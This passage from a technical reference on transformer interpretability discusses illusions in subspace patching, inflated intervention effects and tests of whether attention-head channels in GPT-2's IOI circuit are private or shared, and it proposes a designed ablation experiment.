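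Wu and colleagues also question whether the network has one true description. Copying x can be written as x − x + x, which contains more than one copy of the input. If we rotate the hidden layer, the supposedly illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and a different pair of directions becomes disconnected and dormant. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but reply that the same rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, and that these components seem to do different jobs.

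Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets about 91% of the prompts right. Wu and colleagues report accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model, and interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also criticise relying on the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues defend this measure on the grounds that four heads write the position signal and three mainly read it, so changing a single component can matter without reversing the answer.

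If stronger examples were found, Wu and colleagues would regard them as evidence of "latent causal structure", meaning something the network can do under intervention. That would be useful to someone who wants to control a model, but it would not show that the network relies on the direction when processing ordinary prompts. In this case, the effect of patching the whole MLP suggests that it doesn't.

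### Testing the inhibition channel

Merullo and colleagues checked their inhibition channel for the same problem. Patching its subspaces between closely matched IOI prompts reduced the logit difference by 97.5%, with an interchange accuracy of 35%. They compared these figures with those Makelov and colleagues reported: −8% and 0.0% for the whole MLP, and 111.5% and 45.1% for the attention direction.

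The comparison shows that the channel can control much of the model's choice between the names. But the −8% is a poor baseline for the channel's effect, because it comes from the layer-8 MLP rather than the S-inhibition heads that write the channel. Testing whether the measured effect is inflated requires comparing it with the effect of patching those heads whole.

Wang and colleagues inverted the position signal in all four heads' outputs, which reduced the logit difference by 128%. The channel's 97.5% is about three quarters of that. The ratio is approximate because the prompts were not identical, but it does not suggest that the channel has a larger effect than the heads themselves.

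An inflated effect is also less likely because Merullo and colleagues took the directions from the weights instead of training them to change the answer. These directions can still have parts that the name movers do not read, so the test supports the channel's causal role but does not rule out some contribution from a dormant direction.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

The trained stream direction in the IOI experiment had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) study this kind of excess. They call a learned effect inflated if it exceeds the effect of patching the entire state at the same location, which they use as a reference because copying a whole state involves no training.

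Let Δ be the difference between the two prompts' states, and let w be the gradient of the output measure. To first order, patching the whole state changes the output by w · Δ. If P projects onto any chosen part, then

w · Δ = w · PΔ + w · (Δ − PΔ)

The effects of orthogonal parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

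This can happen even when the state has changed in only one direction. Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of about 1.21, and patching only the direction at right angles to that one has an effect of about −0.21. The halfway patch moves the state by about 0.35 along the second coordinate, which did not differ between the prompts, and the right-angle patch moves it by the same amount in the opposite direction. If w is instead (0, 1), patching the whole state has no effect, but patching the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the form of Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

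For a single pair of prompts, the largest effect that one direction can have is

½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

If the angle between w and Δ is θ, this is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state. At 60° the ratio is 1.5, and at 80° it is about 3.4.

### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested these predictions on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included grammatical agreement, sentiment, factual questions and IOI. They first intervened on the last position's state after the final layer. Everything that affects the next-token prediction passes through this state, so patching all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. They call this effect T.

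The usual DAS objective is cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability of the desired answer. With this objective, the effect of a single direction exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect ranged from 1.64T to 3.00T, depending on the model. The researchers then repeated the training from the same starting directions but penalised the squared difference between the direction's effect and each pair's total effect. The resulting effects differed from T by a median of 3.0%. The network, prompts and starting directions were the same in both cases, so changing the objective removed most of the excess.

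Most locations inside a network carry only part of the total effect, so the researchers measured the whole-state effect, G, at each location in six smaller models. The effects of cross-entropy directions significantly exceeded G at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations that the change in the prompt could affect. At 4,300 locations, these directions had an effect even though whole-state patching showed no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04T.

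A squared-error objective with target T still produced effects above G inside the network. Changing the target to G brought the effects close to G. The target therefore has to match what the network produces at that location, not the change the researcher wants to see in the answer.

Inflation can occur without training. Outside IOI, the difference between average activations gave 0.88 times the whole-state effect and the average gradient gave 0.93 times, summed over all locations. The untrained direction halfway between the two gave 2.11 times. A channel-finding method that combines activations with gradients could therefore inflate its results.

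A direction whose effect stays below the whole-state effect, T, may still describe the mechanism poorly. On an IOI task with twenty names, no single direction had an average effect above T in any model, because different pairs of names need different directions. With 16 or more trained directions, the effects exceeded T.

### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting three things beside the effect of a learned direction.

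1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same location. Inside the network, also patch it together with one other region of the same layer, and use whichever gives this location the larger contribution.
2. Report the ratio between the learned effect and this reference, with a confidence interval. If the ratio is clearly above one, do not treat the excess as stronger evidence that the network uses the location. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence of this at all.
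3. Repeat the intervention with all later attention weights frozen, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

One example uses a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, where the patch reverses the sentiment. At the verb in layer 10, patching the trained direction has an effect of 0.86T, while patching the whole state has an effect of about 0.1T. With attention frozen, the direction's effect falls to 0.09T. The direction therefore changes the answer mainly by changing how later heads attend to the verb. Patching the whole state there changes their attention less.

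The check measures the size of an effect and doesn't identify the correct direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Makelov and colleagues' trained stream direction exceeds the whole-state effect, although other evidence supports its role. The attention direction stays below it, at 111.5%. They also leave open whether an effect that the whole state does not produce is an illusion or a latent ability. They swapped residual-stream states between prompts and did not ablate individual heads.

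### Comparing the whole head, the channel and the complement

Let δ be the deviation of a head's output from its average, and let g be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that output. Removing δ changes the logit difference by approximately −g · δ. This is the sum of −g · Pδ, where Pδ is the part of δ in the channel, and −g · (δ − Pδ), the contribution of the complement. A report on a channel should therefore give the effects of removing the whole deviation, only the channel part and only the complement, ablating at the head's output in each case, on the same prompts and with the same averages.

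If the effects of the channel and the complement do not add up to the effect of the whole head, the network is responding nonlinearly. To second order, the difference is

E_whole − E_channel − E_complement ≈ (Pδ)ᵀ H (δ − Pδ)

where each E is a change in the logit difference and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The right-hand side measures how much the effect of one part depends on the presence of the other. The following drops in logit difference are invented to show some possible patterns.

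| Whole head | Channel | Complement | Sum of the parts | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | The channel has most of the effect |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.2 | The two parts have opposite effects |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Backup heads respond only when both parts are missing |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Either part is nearly enough for a later component |

Repeating the three ablations with the normalisation divisor or the attention weights frozen can help locate the nonlinearity. For example, if the parts add up once attention is frozen, changes in attention caused the discrepancy.

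The illusion can occur even when the effects of removing each part add up to the effect of removing the whole. In the earlier example, where the output deviates by 2c, removing the whole deviation leaves the reading along m at 0. Removing only the projection onto (c + m)/√2 changes the reading to −1, and removing only the complement changes it to +1. These two changes sum to zero, even though the head never sends a signal along m. We can see from this comparison that the parts have opposite effects, but not why.

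### Real cancellation between parts of an output

A channel's effect can exceed the whole head's effect if the head also sends another signal with the opposite effect. Suppose the head's output raises the logit difference by 0.9 through one reader and lowers it by 0.7 through another. Removing the whole head lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, but removing just the helpful channel lowers it by 0.9. The larger number correctly measures that channel's contribution. This may happen with the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit, whose effects through the S-inhibition heads' values and keys appeared to be opposite.

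Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether cancellation could explain the excess. Some of their grammar prompts changed both the subject noun and whether it was singular or plural, so the effect of changing the noun might have offset the effect of changing the number. They built new pairs that changed only the number. Trained directions still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task, by about as much as before. Changing only the noun had an average effect of zero. Cancellation between these two features therefore does not explain the excess, although it may still explain a particular head's result.

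A researcher can tell real cancellation from the illusion by plotting the head's unedited outputs along the directions that the downstream component responds to. In real cancellation, these outputs vary along both helpful and harmful directions on ordinary prompts, and removing one leaves the other at its usual value. In the illusion, the ablation gives the component a signal along a direction in which the head's output hardly ever varies.

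Another comparison is to cut the head's entire connection to the same reader. With the divisor frozen and the MLPs between the head and the reader held fixed, this cut removes exactly what the head sends and cannot turn unread variation into a new signal. If the full cut also has a larger effect than removing the whole head, the excess must come from opposing effects elsewhere or from nonlinearity. If removing a narrow direction has a larger effect than removing the whole head but the full cut does not, the reader may be receiving two signals that cancel, or the chosen direction may mix a strongly read direction with a weakly read one.

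## Whether a channel belongs to one writer and one reader

A channel between two components can have a real effect even if other heads write along the same directions or other components read them. Wang asks whether a transformer's components broadcast over common channels or communicate one to one over private ones. Removing a private channel tests a single connection, but subtracting a shared one from the writer's output also disturbs the channel's other readers, as it did reader B in the four-dimensional example. Other writers may also still supply the signal.

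### Counting the writers and the readers

The following measure is this reference's own. Let v be a unit vector along a one-dimensional channel. What a reader finds along v is the sum of every earlier component's contribution, v · x = Σ_w v · h_w, so writer w's share of the variance is

cov(v · h_w, v · x) / var(v · x)

The shares add up to 1, and a share is negative if a component tends to cancel the others. Readers are harder to count, because a component can respond to v without affecting the model's output. Researchers have to change the signal for one reader at a time and measure the effect.

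At least four S-inhibition heads write the position signal in the IOI circuit, and its three main readers are the name movers. There is also a general reason to expect shared channels. A previous-token head writes at every position before the model has processed the later tokens that might use its output, so it can't tailor that output to them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* hypothesizes that such heads must therefore apply one rule everywhere, leaving later heads to look up what they need. This fits the preprint's finding that the outputs of previous-token and duplicate-token heads are easy to predict from average behaviour, while those of induction heads and name movers are not.

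Wang's map gives some support to the idea that channels are private. Many writers and readers are less aligned than chance would predict, which keeps the writer's signals away from that reader. In Pythia, strongly connected pairs appear within the first thousand training steps, and the pairs less aligned than chance develop later. But the score compares whole subspaces, and Wang's interventions removed either a community of heads or two directions from the entire stream, so neither the score nor the interventions show whether any particular channel is private.

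### Five heads that write a position signal

*Attention Mean Fields* tests a shared channel more directly, in GPT-2 small. The researchers predicted each head's average output from the types of tokens involved, then ranked the heads by how far their actual output differed from the prediction. Heads 1.2, 1.3, 1.8, 1.10 and 2.7 were among the top seven. For these five heads, the current token's position explained 90% to 99% of the variation in output left after subtracting the average for that token type.

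Three of them (1.3, 1.8 and 2.7) attend almost entirely to the first token of the text, which provides the same vector at every position, but the amount of attention varies with the current position. In head 1.3, a linear function of the positional embedding predicts this amount almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The head therefore writes a fixed vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the position.

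To find the channel, the researchers fitted the variation in the five heads' outputs as a linear function of GPT-2's positional embeddings. They took the top 20 principal directions of the fitted part, which captured 88% of the variance in the heads' combined output. They then projected these directions out of chosen heads' outputs during a forward pass and measured the rise in next-token loss.

| Intervention | Rise in loss (nats) |
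|---|---|
| Remove the 20 directions from the five writing heads | 0.0117 |
| Remove them from layer-1 heads that do not write into them | 0.0003 |
| Remove a random 20-dimensional subspace | 0.0011 |

The rise was largest for tokens inside numbers, at 0.028 nats, and almost zero for punctuation, at 0.002 nats. The original positional embeddings were still in the residual stream, so later layers evidently use the heads' new copy as well. The copy lies mostly in different directions from the embeddings. Ten directions contain 99.8% of the embeddings' variance over the positions tested, but those ten contain at most 18.8% of the variance in any of the five heads' positional output.

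Attention changed most in the layer-2 heads. They read the stream before head 2.7 adds its output, so their response must come from the four writers in layer 1. The changes in deeper layers were smaller and could be indirect, because a layer-2 head that attends differently also writes a different output.

The five writers share only some directions. The researchers measured overlap as the average squared cosine between two heads' position subspaces. Random subspaces of this size have an overlap of about 0.004. The overlap was 0.61 for heads 1.2 and 1.10 but only 0.02 for heads 1.8 and 2.7. The researchers call the result a "partially redundant bus", with a few heavily shared channels and others that mostly belong to one head.

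The controls are weaker than the ratios suggest. Removing the position subspace raised the loss 38 times as much for the writing heads as for the non-writing heads, but the non-writing heads had little output in that subspace to remove. For the writing heads, it also raised the loss about 11 times as much as removing a random 20-dimensional subspace. But the position subspace contains 88% of the heads' output variance, about 34 times the 20/768, or 2.6%, that a random subspace contains on average. By this rough calculation, the random removal did more damage per unit of variance. Part of either effect may also come from deleting the heads' average output along the removed directions. The experiment shows that the model uses the position signal, but not that these directions matter more than others with the same variance.

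The result also does not hold in every model. The researchers found no such group of early heads in Gemma-2 2B, where rotary encoding keeps absolute position out of the values.

### Components that span several heads

The position experiment treats each head as a separate writer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives evidence that a single head may be the wrong unit. The researchers divided the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into rank-one components, each of which reads one direction and writes one. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains the components so that only a few are necessary on any input. The model's output should stay nearly the same when the others are partly or wholly removed, even in combinations chosen to change it as much as possible.

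Each layer of this model has six heads, and VPD decomposes the query matrix for all six at once. A query component can therefore read one direction of the stream and pass the result to several heads. Layer 1 used 15 query components and 48 key components, and none had all its weight in a single head. The researchers consider this only weak evidence of a shared computation, so they tested specific components.

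Query component 316 and key component 329 are necessary on nearly every token. Together they raise attention to recent tokens in several heads. When the researchers ablated component 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that normally attends to them, including 1.1, the layer's clearest previous-token head. Ablating any other query component had no distinguishable effect on this behaviour.

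A channel into component 316 has several heads as readers, even though it involves only one direction of the stream. Cutting the path into one head's query would leave the signal in the other heads' queries. Together with key component 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, component 316 also directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Removing what 316 reads would therefore disturb at least two behaviours.

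The components of the value and output matrices also have their weight spread across heads. If r_1 to r_6 are the heads' attention-weighted values, then an output component adds

u (v_1 · r_1 + … + v_6 · r_6)

to the stream. This is a single number along a single direction u, but all six heads can contribute to it. Suppose three heads contribute 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and the others nothing. Projecting u out of the first head's output removes only half of the signal, because the writer is really the component and not the head.

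The model might use several heads for one attention pattern because each copies different information. To test this, the researchers compared the subspaces that the layer-1 heads read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. For the previous-token behaviour, the read subspaces overlapped about as much as random subspaces or slightly less, and the write subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. The researchers call these effects very weak. The evidence that heads share a rule for where to attend is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they write to a common channel.

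The decomposition is also only approximate. Keeping only the components that VPD marks as necessary raises the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training compute. The decomposition also fails under a longer search for damaging combinations. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 25.3 after 160. The researchers argue, however, that complete robustness would not be desirable.

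### Several writers for one reader

It is uncertain whether VPD finds meaningful components in larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one MLP matrix in Gemma-2 2B. They showed a language model four texts on which one component was active and a fifth on which a different component was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model succeeded 20% of the time for VPD components, which is no better than guessing, and 62% of the time for components from their own method. The test did not involve attention, so it doesn't contradict the finding that query components span several heads.

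Their method ties each weight component to a sparse feature of the model's activations, which switches the component on or off. It trains the components to reproduce the weight matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through the later layers. They evaluated it on one matrix in each of three models, including an attention output matrix in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3.

To find connections, they score a writing component 1 and a reading component 2 by

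E[g_2 e_1] (u_1 · v_2)

where e_1 is how strongly component 1 writes, g_2 is 1 when component 2 is active and 0 otherwise, u_1 is the direction written and v_2 is the direction read. The dot product measures alignment, as the composition score does, and the average adds information about how the model uses the connection on real text. The average can also hide a connection. If component 1 writes +4 on half of the relevant tokens and −4 on the other half, the score is zero, even though the reader receives a strong signal each time.

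Cao and colleagues applied the method to the IOI circuit and found that a component of duplicate-token head 3.0 and a component of induction head 5.5 both provide input to S-inhibition head 8.6. The score only ranks candidate connections, so they checked selected ones by patching and by editing the weights. Even a confirmed connection need not be exclusive to one writer and one reader, since head 8.6 receives signals from at least two writers.

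Different groups of heads can also supply much the same signal. Researchers can make some models perform a task by recording the outputs of a few heads on examples of that task, summing them, and adding the sum while the model processes an unrelated prompt. They call the sum a function vector. *Attention Mean Fields* compares two ways of choosing ten such heads in Gemma-2 2B. For antonyms, the two sets shared only two heads, but the first set's sum produced the right answer 57% of the time and the second's 79%. For capital cities, the figures were 91% and 1%, so the sets were not interchangeable on every task. These experiments show which heads can supply a usable signal, but not which heads the model needs on ordinary prompts.

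Redundant writers can make a channel look unimportant when an experiment removes only one writer's contribution. Suppose two writers each add 4 to the attention score of one position, and the only other position has a score of 0. The reader gives the first position 99.97% of its attention. Removing either writer's contribution alone lowers this to 98.2%, but removing both lowers it to 50%.

### An experiment on one connection

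The following experiment, designed for this reference, tests whether S-inhibition head 8.6 has a private channel to the query of name mover 9.9 at the last token of an IOI prompt. This connection is a good test case because researchers already know other likely writers (7.3, 7.9 and 8.10) and other likely readers (9.6 and 10.0).

Let h be the output of head 8.6, h̄ its average over prompts with three unrelated names, and δ = h − h̄. We can use half of the prompts to choose a few directions from the covariance of what 9.9's query receives from 8.6, fixing them before we measure any effect on the model's answers. Let P be the projection onto these directions. We can then compare five interventions.

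| Intervention | What changes |
|---|---|
| Whole-head ablation | Every reader receives h̄ from head 8.6 |
| Path cut | Only 9.9's query receives h̄ |
| Projection at the writer | Every reader receives h − Pδ |
| Projection at the reader's input | Only 9.9's query receives h − Pδ |
| Removal of the complement | Every reader receives h̄ + Pδ |

The path cut and the projection at the reader's input should subtract the vector from the stream only where head 9.9 computes its query, which also rules out routes through the layer-8 MLP. The whole experiment should be run with the layer-normalisation divisor frozen, then repeated with it free. It should measure both the drop in logit difference and the change in 9.9's attention to the two names, because backup heads can hide an effect on the logits.

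Finally, remove the same directions from the outputs of the other three S-inhibition heads, one head at a time and then from all four heads together. If E_w is the drop from removing the channel from head w alone and E_all is the drop from removing it from all four, then

E_all − Σ_w E_w

is near zero when the writers' contributions simply add up, and positive when the writers can substitute for one another. The following drops in logit difference are invented to show how the main results would differ.

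| Whole head | Path cut | Projection at the writer | Projection at the reader's input | Complement removed | Channel removed from all four heads | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.47 | One writer and one reader |
| 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.10 | One writer and several readers |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 1.85 | Several writers whose effects add up |
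| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.85 | Redundant writers |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.10 | The chosen directions miss most of the signal |
| 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.12 | Head 8.6 acts mainly through other connections |

The gap between the two projections estimates the effect through readers other than 9.9's query. If those readers have opposite effects, the effects can cancel, so a small gap should be followed by separate tests of 9.6 and 10.0.

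A projection should also have a larger effect than removing other directions with the same variance. For a one-dimensional channel, take two principal directions of δ, e_a and e_b, with variances λ_a and λ_b. The direction cos θ e_a + sin θ e_b has variance

λ_a cos² θ + λ_b sin² θ

so a suitable θ gives any variance between the two. If the channel's variance is 3 and the two directions have variances of 5 and 1, θ = 45° matches it. Random choices of the pair give many such controls, and the same idea extends to several dimensions. No match exists if the channel is itself the direction of greatest variance, in which case the researcher should report how far the controls fall short. As with Huang's random sets of heads, 1,000 draws allow a p-value as low as 0.001.

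| Control | Result that would weaken the claim | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspaces of 8.6's output with equal rank and variance | As large an effect as the channel | Removing that much variation is enough, whatever the directions |
| Directions chosen for an unrelated reader's query | As large an effect on 9.9's attention | The directions are not specific to 9.9 |
| The same directions in other writers, including heads outside the circuit | A similar effect | The channel does not belong to 8.6 alone |
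| Held-out prompts with new names and templates, in both name orders | The effect disappears or reverses | The directions fit only the prompts used to find them |
| Ordinary text, with the projection applied at every position | The loss rises more than under the random removals | Head 8.6 also uses the channel outside this task |

The unrelated reader should have directions that overlap little with the channel. The loss on ordinary text should also be broken down by token type, since the average can hide an effect concentrated in one type, as it did for numbers in the position experiment.

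If removing the channel matters only when all four heads lose it, it makes sense to treat their combined output as the writer and compute the directions from the covariance of the summed outputs. The sum varies little where two heads cancel each other, so this leaves out directions that look important in each head but hardly change what 9.9 receives.
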